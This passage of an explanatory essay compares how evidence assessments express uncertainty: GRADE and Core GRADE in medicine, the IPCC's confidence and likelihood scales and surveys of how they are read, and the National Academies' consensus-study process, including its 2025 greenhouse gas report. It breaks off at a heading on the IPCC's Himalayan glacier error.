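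GRADE's defenders can reply that observational studies do not become more reliable when experiments are impractical. People who eat a lot of red meat also tend to smoke more and exercise less, and the associations between red meat and disease are usually well below the doubling of risk that would justify rating up the evidence. Observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts, but a large trial found otherwise. Reviewers can also use ROBINS-I, a tool that assesses confounding directly instead of assuming it at the start. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues expect the final ratings to be the same either way.

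I'd put the real disagreement elsewhere: in what follows from a low rating.

 

Even when the evidence is of low certainty, a health agency may reasonably advise people to eat less processed meat, because the change is a small burden and unlikely to hurt them. A panel that accepts the same certainty rating but gives more weight to people's enjoyment of meat may reasonably decline to give that advice.

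The argument about mechanistic evidence, meaning knowledge of how something works, became prominent with face masks. A 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to the spread of flu-like and Covid-like illness. Critics pointed to laboratory evidence that masks filter out particles carrying viruses. That evidence is indirect, because a mask that filters well in a laboratory does little for someone who takes it off to eat with friends. The trials were also indirect evidence of what happens when people wear good masks consistently, because many participants did not wear theirs as instructed.

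Some results, such as those of penicillin, are dramatic enough to need no formal comparison. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues give the examples of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and adrenaline for severe allergic reactions.

Others think that GRADE rates trials too generously. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a 2025 letter to the BMJ, argues that people use GRADE to lend credibility to badly designed trials. Its main example is breast cancer screening, though the letter acknowledges that GRADE was not formally applied there. The general warning is still fair, since a well-run trial can measure the wrong thing, and reviewers will catch this only if they take indirectness seriously.

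### When "low certainty" becomes "does not work"

Low certainty that a treatment works is not evidence that it doesn't, though people often treat it that way in public arguments. The stroke drug in the worked example has a low rating, but the best estimate is still that it prevents a quarter of strokes. To conclude that it does not work, reviewers would need an interval that excluded any important benefit, and the drug's interval extends to 45 fewer strokes per 1,000.

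Commentators made a related mistake when they applied the mask review's finding to a different claim, presenting it as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief responded that the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

GRADE's developers have tried to prevent such misreadings with standard phrases. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, the effects are "very uncertain". The phrases help, but "may" is weak in ordinary English, and a reader could take "may reduce strokes" to mean almost nothing, so it is safer to give the estimate and its interval as well.

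### Core GRADE and later changes

By 2025 the official guidance was spread over two decades of papers, some of them out of date, as Guyatt and colleagues (2025) complain in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. Between April and June that year they published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven BMJ articles. It covers comparisons between two treatments and provides flow charts for the main decisions. Raters choose between only two thresholds, no effect and the minimal important difference, because many users had struggled with further thresholds for moderate and large effects. Under Core GRADE, raters also no longer raise the certainty rating on the grounds that confounding would work against the effect.

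The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE, and it discourages modified versions of its method in general. Its own *GRADE Handbook* was last fully updated in 2013, and according to GRADEpro's *GRADE Book* page, a new official book will completely replace it by the end of 2026. Cochrane (2025) describes major changes in the book based on "decision thresholds", which mark how large a benefit or harm must be to affect a decision.

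The two versions agree on the central point that raters should say which threshold they are using. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, recommend this in place of an older scheme that classified ratings by how much context the raters had considered. Guyatt is a co-author of that paper, so the groups behind the two versions overlap. The versions can still produce different ratings. Reviewers assessing an observational study of a drug given mainly to the sickest patients could raise the certainty rating to moderate under the official method, but would have to leave it at low under Core GRADE unless the effect was large or increased with the dose.

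## How the IPCC words its uncertainty

Medical researchers designed GRADE for treatments they can compare. But IPCC authors have only one Earth to study, and much of their evidence comes from physical theory, temperature records, ancient ice and computer models. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them two scales for describing how sure they are. The confidence scale rates in words how well the evidence and scientific agreement support a finding, and the likelihood scale gives a range of probabilities.

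### Choosing a confidence level

A chapter team first looks at the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and rates it as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research reach the same conclusion. The team then rates agreement among scientists in the field, rather than among the chapter's authors, as low, medium or high. Agreement differs from consistency because ten weak studies can all find the same thing without persuading many researchers.

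IPCC author teams combine their ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. They have no formula for this, so two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the two ratings. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they included them.

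How much the authors can say depends on what they know about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| It is ambiguous or too poorly understood to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement |
| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| Its rough size, to within a factor of about ten | Confidence, if possible |
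| A range of values | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or a number |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

In the last two cases, confidence should already be high or very high, so the authors need not state it. A reader who sees "very likely" alone should therefore assume the authors thought the evidence was good.

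### The likelihood scale

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms marked with an asterisk are optional. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", and the strongest term is the most informative. "About as likely as not" describes an outcome with a middling probability, and authors should not use it to mean that they don't know. When authors have enough information to give a probability range such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to any of the terms.

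Authors can also state a finding as fact, without a confidence level or probability, when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2007, for example, the IPCC called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

### Traceable accounts

For every key finding, the authors must include in the chapter a traceable account of the evidence, how they weighed it and what they assumed. A reader who doubts a sentence in the Summary for Policymakers can follow its section reference back to this account and then to the original studies.

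Authors often combine several specific claims from a chapter into one broader claim in the summary, with a single confidence level, which makes the summary's claim harder to trace back to the chapter. For example, a chapter might give high confidence to crop losses in one region and medium confidence to losses in another. A summary that gives medium confidence to losses in both may be reasonable, but readers can't check it unless the authors explain how they combined the two findings.

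Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and that authors may stay too close to the figures in the previous report. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion, much as experts do in the first round of a Delphi exercise.

### One finding from start to finish

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and the climate had time to settle. The Sixth Assessment's estimate of it shows how the steps work together.

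1. **Evidence.** The authors used four main kinds: studies of clouds and other processes that amplify or reduce warming, temperature records since the nineteenth century, evidence about ancient climates, and statistical links between the behaviour of climate models and observations. These have different weaknesses, so an error in one would not necessarily affect the rest.
2. **Agreement.** The authors judged that the different kinds of evidence agreed well.
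3. **Likelihood.** They could estimate probabilities, so they gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.
4. **Confidence.** They had high confidence in the likely range and in the lower end of the very likely range. They had only medium confidence in the 5°C upper end, because the evidence was better at ruling out low values than high ones.
5. **Traceable account.** They set out the evidence and their reasoning in the chapter on the Earth's energy budget, in the Working Group I report.

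A likely range can leave about a third of the probability in its "tails", the values outside the range, and readers can't tell from the word "likely" how much lies on each side. If the two tails are equally probable, there is about a 17% chance of more than 4°C and a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Someone who plans only for the likely range is then ignoring about a one-in-six chance of a worse result. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe the tails where they can, because an improbable outcome can still be a large risk if it would do enough damage.

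### How the scheme changed, and what authors use now

The IPCC first gave all its working groups common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment, but Working Group I preferred likelihood terms and Working Group II preferred confidence levels. The guidance for the fourth assessment (IPCC 2005) gave each confidence level a number, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The groups still applied the guidance differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group III used only the ratings of evidence and agreement, and Working Group II mixed confidence with likelihood.

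In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC. It recommended that authors explain how they reached their ratings and stop using the confidence scale to put probabilities on vaguely defined outcomes. The IPCC's new guidance that November removed the numbers from the confidence scale and made the evaluation of evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding in all three working groups.

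That guidance is now 16 years old and still seems to apply. The IPCC kept it for the sixth assessment so that the reports would be consistent with the previous set. In February 2026, the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in Reading, cited it as the basis for confidence statements. The briefing, which the IPCC has not formally endorsed, also called GRADE "complementary" to the guidance.

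A replacement would come awkwardly late for at least one working group. Outside experts reviewed the first full draft of the Working Group I report from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The authors then met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November to work through the comments (Davies, 2026, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*).

More detailed advice for particular subjects may be easier to introduce. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, argue that IPCC authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment that another team couldn't replicate. They propose that authors assessing the effects of past climate policies base their confidence on systematic reviews where these exist. Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author of the paper.

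### How authors interpret the terms

The scheme works only if the people writing the reports know what the words mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment cycle. In 2018, 346 people opened the survey, though many skipped questions.

Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. With so few physical scientists, the exact percentage means little, but the difference fits what some respondents wrote. One social scientist described being "shoehorned" into language that did not suit research on human choices and values.

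In the survey, Kause and colleagues also asked the experts what range of probabilities each phrase represented. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

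Across eight questions of this kind, 29% of the experts who named a single discipline got none right, compared with 8% of those who named several.

The test was strict, because an expert who answered "60% to 90%" for "likely" was marked wrong even though the official boundaries are meant to be fuzzy. Many respondents may also have been new to the IPCC. Even so, these are poor results for people whose job was to use the terms. The scale is easy to misremember. Kause and colleagues themselves give the range for "very likely" as 66–100% at one point in their paper.

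Adding "medium confidence" moved both ends of the experts' ranges towards 50%, although it doesn't change the official probabilities. The experts seem to have treated doubt about the evidence as a reason to change the probability.

Janzwood's interviews, as summarised by Kause and colleagues, suggest that IPCC authors differ in how they use the likelihood and confidence scales. Some treat the two as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" express much the same degree of trust. Others use likelihood for the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence for their opinion of that result.

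Suppose a set of models gives a 95% probability that a glacier region will lose half its ice, but IPCC authors think the models are too simple. They could write "likely", lowering the probability to allow for the models' faults, or they could write "very likely (medium confidence)", keeping the probability and stating their doubt separately. A reader who doesn't know which method they used may count the same doubt twice, or miss it. One author of the 2019 report on oceans and ice said his team had lowered its glacier projections to medium confidence for this reason, but had not done so consistently.

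Practice also varies between working groups. In a 2017 analysis cited by Kause and colleagues, Mach and colleagues attributed some of this variation to the traditions of different disciplines. Physical scientists often have model results that they can turn into probabilities, but researchers who study institutions or behaviour seldom do.

Confidence has become the dominant scale in the IPCC's special reports. In the Summaries for Policymakers of the three reports published in 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98% of the uncertainty terms. The summaries contained almost no ratings of evidence and agreement, though these remained common in the chapters. They also contained almost no findings of low certainty, which authors tended to leave out because space was short and they expected governments to ask why the findings were there. Someone who reads only a summary could conclude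 that the science is more settled than the chapters suggest.

Some inconsistencies have simpler causes. Authors write in their spare time, and some add the uncertainty terms at the end, once they know which findings will go into the summary. They also sometimes use these terms in their everyday sense. The 2019 report on land stated that large changes in crop choice would "likely be necessary", with no sign that anyone had estimated a probability.

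### How readers interpret them

Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to assign probabilities to likelihood terms in sentences from IPCC reports. As Kause and colleagues recount, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, giving "very likely" a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the outcome won't happen, at least three times the chance the IPCC meant.

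People's existing beliefs about climate change also affect the probabilities they assign to the IPCC's terms. A sceptic and an activist can read the same sentence and each think it supports their view more than it does. Readers disagree more about positive terms such as "likely" than about negative ones such as "unlikely".

The simplest remedy is to print the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)". Budescu and colleagues found that readers' interpretations then came closer to the official ranges and varied less. A table of definitions elsewhere in the report helps less, because readers have to find it and remember it.

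In 2010, the InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC express uncertainty in numbers as well as words. The IPCC replied that it would show the definitions of its terms more often and encourage authors to give more precise probabilities. It could go further and print the probability range every time it uses a term. This would make sentences longer, but that seems a small drawback compared with a misunderstanding of 20 percentage points.

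Numbers would help much less with confidence levels, because the IPCC has not assigned official numbers to them since 2010. Readers have to guess how much more reliable a high-confidence finding is than a medium-confidence one.

### Whether confidence is another probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. Some critics find this hard to accept because, on the common Bayesian view, a probability is a measure of how strongly someone believes a claim. On this view, if authors have high confidence that sea level will rise faster, they must think it probable, and they could say how probable.

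Attaching confidence to something that is already a probability is stranger. Suppose IPCC experts think there is an 80% chance that the right probability for an event is 90%, and a 20% chance that it is 50%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Someone betting once on the event needs only the 82%, so the confidence level seems to add nothing.

The IPCC's confidence ratings add information to a stated probability if more evidence may arrive. A coin that has been tossed thousands of times and found to be fair has a 50% probability of landing heads, and one more toss will hardly change that estimate. A coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances, also has a 50% probability of landing heads, but a single toss will move the estimate to 0% or 100%. A government deciding whether to act now or wait for more research would want to know which kind of 50% it had.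 A confidence rating can supply that information, provided that authors use it to describe the strength of the evidence and don't also adjust the probability.

### Whether agreement is evidence

The other dispute is over whether to rate agreement separately from evidence. Experts who have read the same studies add little information by agreeing, so authors who rate both may be counting those studies twice. If researchers agree because they trained together or use related climate models, their agreement adds even less.

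Authors can learn something from expert agreement that they can't learn from a count of papers, since specialists may doubt an apparently strong set of studies for reasons that nobody has published. But Mastrandrea and colleagues explain how to judge evidence in much more detail than how to judge agreement. Experts in the Kause survey gave somewhat more weight to evidence than to agreement, and 14% declined to choose any confidence level for "robust evidence, low agreement". Declining makes sense, because robust evidence is supposed to be consistent, and it is unclear why informed scientists would disagree about it.

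One respondent used only the separate ratings, doubting that they could be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Mach and colleagues, by contrast, proposed dropping the confidence scale and combining evidence and agreement into five levels of "scientific understanding". Separate ratings seem better for the chapters, where readers may want to know whether a finding is weak because few people have studied it or because those who have studied it disagree. A single level is easier to use in a summary.

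### A mathematical link between the scales

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report seems to express both high and medium confidence about the same outcome, a climate sensitivity above 6°C. It states with medium confidence that sensitivity is very unlikely to be above 6°C. It also states with high confidence that sensitivity is likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the second finding implies that the probability of a value above 6°C is no more than about a third, and that implication should also carry high confidence.

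In 2018, in the journal *Climatic Change*, Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed attaching confidence to the probability statement instead of the outcome. The authors would then be making two compatible claims:

| Confidence | Probability that sensitivity exceeds 6°C |
|---|---|
| Medium | 0–10% |
| High | 0–33% |

The wider claim is safer, so it deserves more confidence. In the mathematical version, the authors' uncertainty is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Call the set for medium confidence M and the set for high confidence H. Every distribution in M also belongs to H, which includes some others that the authors can't rule out as firmly. For any outcome, the reported range runs from the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it to the highest. Because H contains all of M, its range must be at least as wide:

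lowest in H ≤ lowest in M ≤ highest in M ≤ highest in H

Suppose the three distributions in M put the probability of a sensitivity above 6°C at 0%, 4% and 10%, and H adds two more that put it at 20% and 33%. The table shows the resulting ranges. Findings are consistent with each other if there are nested sets that produce all of them.

This solves the puzzle and shows a useful trade-off between precision and confidence, since authors could offer policymakers a precise estimate with medium confidence and a broader one with high confidence. It does not specify how much evidence either level requires. Authors would also have to abandon a habit, because "likely (medium confidence)" still means 66–100% under the proposal, but the experts in the Kause and colleagues survey tended to move the range towards 50%. Without training, many authors would probably keep using the words as they do now, even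 if the model were adopted.

### Checking whether the words are calibrated

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities within days. If it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, their forecasts are well calibrated. In principle, researchers could do the same for the IPCC by collecting its "very likely" statements and later checking whether at least 90% came true.

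Most IPCC statements are difficult to score for accuracy. Many concern the end of the century or depend on an emissions path that the world may not follow. Nobody will directly observe climate sensitivity, because carbon dioxide won't double and then stay constant for centuries. No later event will settle statements about causes, such as how much of past warming came from greenhouse gases. Confidence levels are even harder to score, because the IPCC has not said since 2010 how often a high-confidence finding should turn out to be right.

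Some near-term projections can be checked against observations. Kause and colleagues quote one from an IPCC report: it is very unlikely that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 will be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average (medium confidence). Scientists will be able to check this after 2035, but they won't learn much about whether the stated probability was right from one result, because an outcome with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

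Even a moderate number of results can be misleading. If 20 independent statements each have exactly a 90% chance of being true, the expected number of failures is two, but there is about a 13% chance of four or more. IPCC statements are not independent, because many rely on the same models, so one fault could make several fail together. The broad categories also make results harder to interpret. If every "likely" statement came true, that would be consistent with a range of 66–100%, but it would suggest that the IPCC could have used a stronger word.

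Researchers could check the IPCC's estimates by comparing each assessment with the next. The likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, and the Sixth Assessment's narrower range lies inside it. This shows that the estimate was stable, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate was right, because each team had read the previous report and may have stayed close to it.

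A quicker test would be to ask authors for 90% probability ranges on climate questions whose answers the organisers know but the authors don't, such as unpublished measurements. If the true values fell outside those ranges much more often than one time in ten, the authors would learn before writing the report that their ranges were too narrow.

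## How the National Academies run a consensus study

A National Academies committee usually works for one or a few federal agencies, whereas the IPCC's authors work for 195 governments. The agencies pay for the study and may badly want a particular answer, so much of the Academies' procedure is meant to limit their influence. A study has four stages: defining the question, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and outside review.

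### Agreeing the question

Academies staff and volunteer board members negotiate the statement of task, schedule and budget with the sponsor. The executive committee of the governing board must approve all three. It often asks for changes and occasionally turns down a study because the question seems badly framed. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* states that sponsors have no control over a study once the task and budget are final.

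This stops an agency from steering a committee whose direction it dislikes, but the agency has already helped write the question. If the agency asks only about pesticide residues in food, the committee can't report on the health of farm workers, because reviewers check that it has stayed within its task. The committee could ask for a wider task, but under the National Academies' current principles, every sponsor must agree to any substantive change.

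A study usually takes 6 to 18 months, according to *Federal Research* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Blair, then a senior Academies official, gave an average of 18 months in *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (2006), and added that agencies often needed another six to nine months to arrange the contract.

In the 1997 financial year, the federal government paid about $145 million for roughly 300 projects, an average of just under $500,000 each, or about $1 million at today's prices. Costs vary considerably. NIH RePORTER's *NASEM Task*, a grant record, puts one study of antibiotic resistance at $1.7 million in 2020.

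### Choosing the committee

Staff collect names of possible committee members from many sources. Sponsors may suggest candidates but can't select them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, which the Academies post for public comment. The committee becomes final only after the members discuss one another's interests and opinions in private at their first meeting.

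Public comment can reveal a financial tie or a missing discipline that the staff overlooked, but people made little use of it at first. In the system's first six months, GAO counted 120 comments, of which 13 were about who was on a committee. Three criticised particular candidates, one of whom the Academies dropped.

The Academies balance members' opinions but try to exclude conflicts of interest. A toxicologist who has written that a pesticide is dangerous may serve, but one who owns shares in the manufacturer would normally have to leave.

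The distinction makes sense because other members can ask the first toxicologist for her evidence, but discussion can't remove the second's financial interest. Applying it depends on the Academies finding out about the shares, however, and critics have identified industry ties that some reports did not mention. The Academies also decide for themselves what counts as a balanced committee.

### Open hearings and closed drafting

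The public may attend when a committee hears evidence from outsiders, unless the material is classified, commercially confidential or personal. Members deliberate and draft the report in private. The Academies post a short summary of each closed meeting that lists the attendees and topics, but not what anyone said. In 139 meetings for which GAO had full records, committees spent 45% of their time in closed session.

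Keeping drafts private prevents sponsors and lobbyists from pressing members over them. Academies officials also told GAO that if drafts were public, people would remember the first one no matter what the committee changed later.

For similar reasons, committees may not brief the sponsor before the review ends. The booklets that EPA reprinted warn that an early briefing could commit members to a position the evidence doesn't fully support. It would also let critics say the sponsor had approved the findings.

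The drawback is that outsiders can see the evidence a committee received and the report it published, but not how its members reached their conclusions.

### Anonymous outside review

When every committee member is satisfied with the draft, it goes to outside reviewers, typically six to eight. The Academies remove the reviewers' names from the comments so that reviewers can write freely and the committee has to judge each criticism on its merits. The committee must answer in writing, either point by point or by main issue, but it doesn't have to agree with the reviewers.

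One or two outside experts, called monitors, judge whether the committee has answered the reviewers adequately, and can send the draft back to the reviewers. This prevents the committee from ignoring an awkward objection. In the 1990s a review took about ten weeks on average.

According to the booklets, the most common fault in drafts is that committees don't document their conclusions well enough. The booklets also advise that committees generally avoid recommending larger agency budgets or more work for the Academies unless the statement of task asks for such recommendations. The first might please a sponsor, and the second would benefit the Academies themselves.

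### The lawsuit behind the rules

Until 1997 the Academies believed that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on government advisory groups, did not apply to them. The Animal Legal Defense Fund and two other groups disagreed and wanted access to the closed meetings of a 16-member Academies committee revising a guide to laboratory animal care. Federal agencies relied on the guide in their regulations.

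The Act covered committees that an agency "established or utilized". In January 1997, a federal appeals court ruled for the animal welfare groups in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*. Judge Silberman reasoned from an earlier Supreme Court opinion that an agency "utilized" a committee if a "quasi-public" body had formed it and the agency relied on its work. He considered the Academy quasi-public because, although its charter calls it a private corporation, Congress had created it to advise the government, which paid for the advice.

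Under the ruling, a federal official would have had to attend every committee meeting, with the power to end it. Each committee would also have needed a government charter, which Academies officials expected to take 6 to 12 months. They asked Congress for an exemption, arguing among other things that scientists might refuse to deliberate in public.

GAO asked 12 current and former committee members whether they would serve if deliberations were open. Three said probably not, six said it would depend on the topic, and two said yes. The Academies had chosen the 12, so the survey is weak support for their case against open deliberations.

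Congress amended the law that December. It exempted Academies committees from the Act, but the U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997) attached conditions to studies that the Academies do under an agreement with a federal agency. No agency may manage or control the committee, and the Academies must publish:

- the members' names and short biographies, with a chance for the public to comment
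- notice of open meetings, and the written material that outsiders give the committee
- a brief summary of each closed meeting
- the final report, or a shortened version if parts are confidential
- the names of the main outside reviewers, once the report is out

If the Academies break these rules, agencies are not allowed to use the advice. An agency that paid for a report therefore has a reason to care about the rules too. The U.S. Code (2023) still contains the exemption.

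### Dissent and the 1956 radiation committee

Most committees reach unanimous agreement. The Academies tell members to seek consensus, but not if doing so would substantially weaken their conclusions, and to describe disagreements openly in the report. As a last resort, a member may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which appears as an appendix. It must stay within the statement of task and describe the majority's views accurately. Reviewers comment on the dissent, but its author does not have to reply formally.

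These rules are fairly generous, but a member who has spent a year working with the others may still prefer a vague sentence to a public quarrel.

The radiation committee that John Beatty studied in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* shows how much a joint text can leave out. In the mid-1950s, when nuclear tests were spreading fallout, the National Academy of Sciences asked a group of mostly geneticists what radiation would do to later generations. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, was the chairman. In 1956 the committee recommended that people's reproductive cells should receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation by the age of 30. (The roentgen is an old unit of exposure.)

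The members agreed that radiation caused mutations and that most mutations were harmful. They disagreed about how to estimate the total harm. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, thought nearly every mutation would eventually do damage and that one could add up the damage over generations. Sewall Wright, another leading geneticist, doubted that such a total meant much. The committee nevertheless presented its recommendation as the joint position of experts.

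Beatty worries that readers could not see how much the members disagreed. If later research had discredited Muller's way of counting, an official who thought the whole committee had relied on it might have abandoned the limit, although some members had supported the limit for other reasons. An official who didn't know about the dispute might have kept the limit without realising that part of the argument for it no longer held.

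There is a reasonable case for giving a single estimate. Officials had to set a limit, and if they had received several rival estimates, they could have picked the most convenient one or decided that geneticists knew nothing useful. Opponents of any limit could have quoted each camp against the other.

But these are arguments for a joint recommendation, and a committee can make one while also publishing the range of its members' estimates and the reasons they differ. That seems better when members agree on what to do but not on the numbers, and the Academies' present rules allow it.

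Some questions are poorly suited to a consensus report. Blair gave the example of Congress asking about the electricity system after a major blackout. A committee of engineers could probably agree on how to make the grid more reliable, but it would have more trouble agreeing on whether to deregulate the industry, which involves trade-offs between economic and social goals.

For questions of the second kind, Blair pointed to the Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional agency where he had once worked. Its staff wrote reports that set out the consequences of different policies. A panel of experts and interested parties advised them but did not have to agree. The drawback was that the reports lacked the authority of well-known experts writing in their own names.

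### The 2025 greenhouse gas study

The Academies pay for a few studies each year from their own funds, usually on subjects they consider important but the government won't sponsor. They began one on 7 August 2025, without a request from any agency, after the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases. The committee's chair, the molecular biologist Shirley Tilghman, said in a National Academies news release (2025) that the aim was to inform the EPA, which had called for public comments.

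The committee published its report on 17 September, less than six weeks after the launch. More than 200 people and organisations had answered its request for information, supplying over 600 peer-reviewed articles, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*.

The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. It found that human emissions were warming the planet and that the warming was harming Americans' health through extreme heat, wildfire smoke and other hazards. The warming was also damaging crops, ecosystems and infrastructure, and further emissions would make these effects worse.

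The committee called the evidence of current and future harm "beyond scientific dispute", referring to the existence of harm, not the size of every effect. It described evidence on some effects, including those on mental health and kidney disease, as still developing. It also acknowledged that better technology had raised farm output.

Republicans in Congress attacked the study before it was finished. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025) reports that James Comer, the committee's chair, opened an investigation on 3 September and objected that no government body seemed to have requested the work. E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies' 'partisan' climate review* quotes him calling the study "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration". He also argued that the "unprecedented short timeline"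 for reviewing 16 years of evidence suggested a predetermined result.

The timeline had a precedent in *Climate Change Science*, a widely cited 2001 report that the Academies completed in one month, though in that case the White House had requested the report. A fast review is easier when earlier assessments have gathered most of the evidence. Anyone who knew those assessments could have predicted the committee's conclusion, but that doesn't show that the committee refused to consider alternatives.

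A better objection to the study is that the Academies' rules mainly separate a committee from an outside sponsor, and this study had none. The Academies chose the question and the timing, paid for the work, appointed the committee and ran the review. Outside funding would at least have meant that someone other than the Academies thought the question worth asking. The 1997 disclosure conditions, as worded, did not apply because the committee did not work under an agreement with an agency. None of this makes the findings wrong, and readers can check the studies that the report cites.

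The investigations continued into 2026. In April, leaders of the House Science Committee sent two letters questioning the study's independence and demanding the Academies' correspondence with donors, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution*. They later complained to the Academies' new president, Neil Shubin, that he was withholding material, according to the committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation*.

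In August, Comer demanded more documents in the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026). As proof that the result was predetermined, he quoted a sentence about the evidence of harm and attributed it to the release announcing the review. The same words appear in the 17 September release, which announced the finished report. If he took them from there, they show only what the study committee had concluded by the end of its review.

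The EPA repealed the endangerment finding despite the Academies' study. It did so on legal grounds and, as E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* notes, backed away from attacking the science. The study and the court case over the Climate Working Group may each have contributed to that retreat, but a review of climate science could not settle what the law allows the EPA to regulate. Environmental and health groups have sued to block the repeal.

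### Federal funding cuts

The Academies depend heavily on funding from the government they advise, which provided about 85% of their money in 1997. When federal agencies cancelled contracts in 2025, the Academies laid off staff, and continuing cuts have limited the number of studies they can take on.

Unpaid experts can't make up for the lost contracts, because staff find the committee members, organise the meetings, help with research and guide the report through review. Blair counted more than 1,000 professional staff in 2006, supporting nearly 10,000 volunteers a year. The Academies' endowment can't replace the contracts either, because it covers only a few studies a year.

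Cuts also affect which subjects the Academies study. The rules against interference protect a committee once it starts work, but they don't require an agency to commission a study whose findings it might dislike. The National Academies acknowledge in their principles that their federally sponsored work will change with the government's priorities, as it has under every administration.

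## Expert review and government approval at the IPCC

Unlike the sponsors of a National Academies study, the IPCC's member governments comment on drafts in writing and then have to agree on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments have most of their influence on this short summary, which is the part most people read, while outside experts mainly influence the long chapters.

### Two rounds of review

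The authors first send their draft chapters to outside experts. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, and for the fifth assessment people only had to declare that they had it. The authors then write a second draft of the chapters and a first draft of the summary. Experts and governments review both drafts at the same time. Finally, governments send written comments on the last draft of the summary before they meet to approve it.

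The IPCC counted these comments on the sixth assessment:

| Stage | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 |
| Second draft | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 |
| Governments' last comments | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 |
| All stages | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 |

The synthesis report, which has only one round of review, drew 6,841 more comments, bringing the total to 206,478, or nearly 290 for each of the 721 authors and review editors. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished report, but until then reviewers may not quote or share what they have read. *Peer Review*, a chapter on how the IPCC handles criticism, connects this openness to a wider change in scientific publishing since the 1990s.

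The review editors check how the authors handle the tens of thousands of reviewers' comments, but serious objections can easily be mixed in with spelling corrections and requests from reviewers to cite their own papers.

### The Himalayan glacier error

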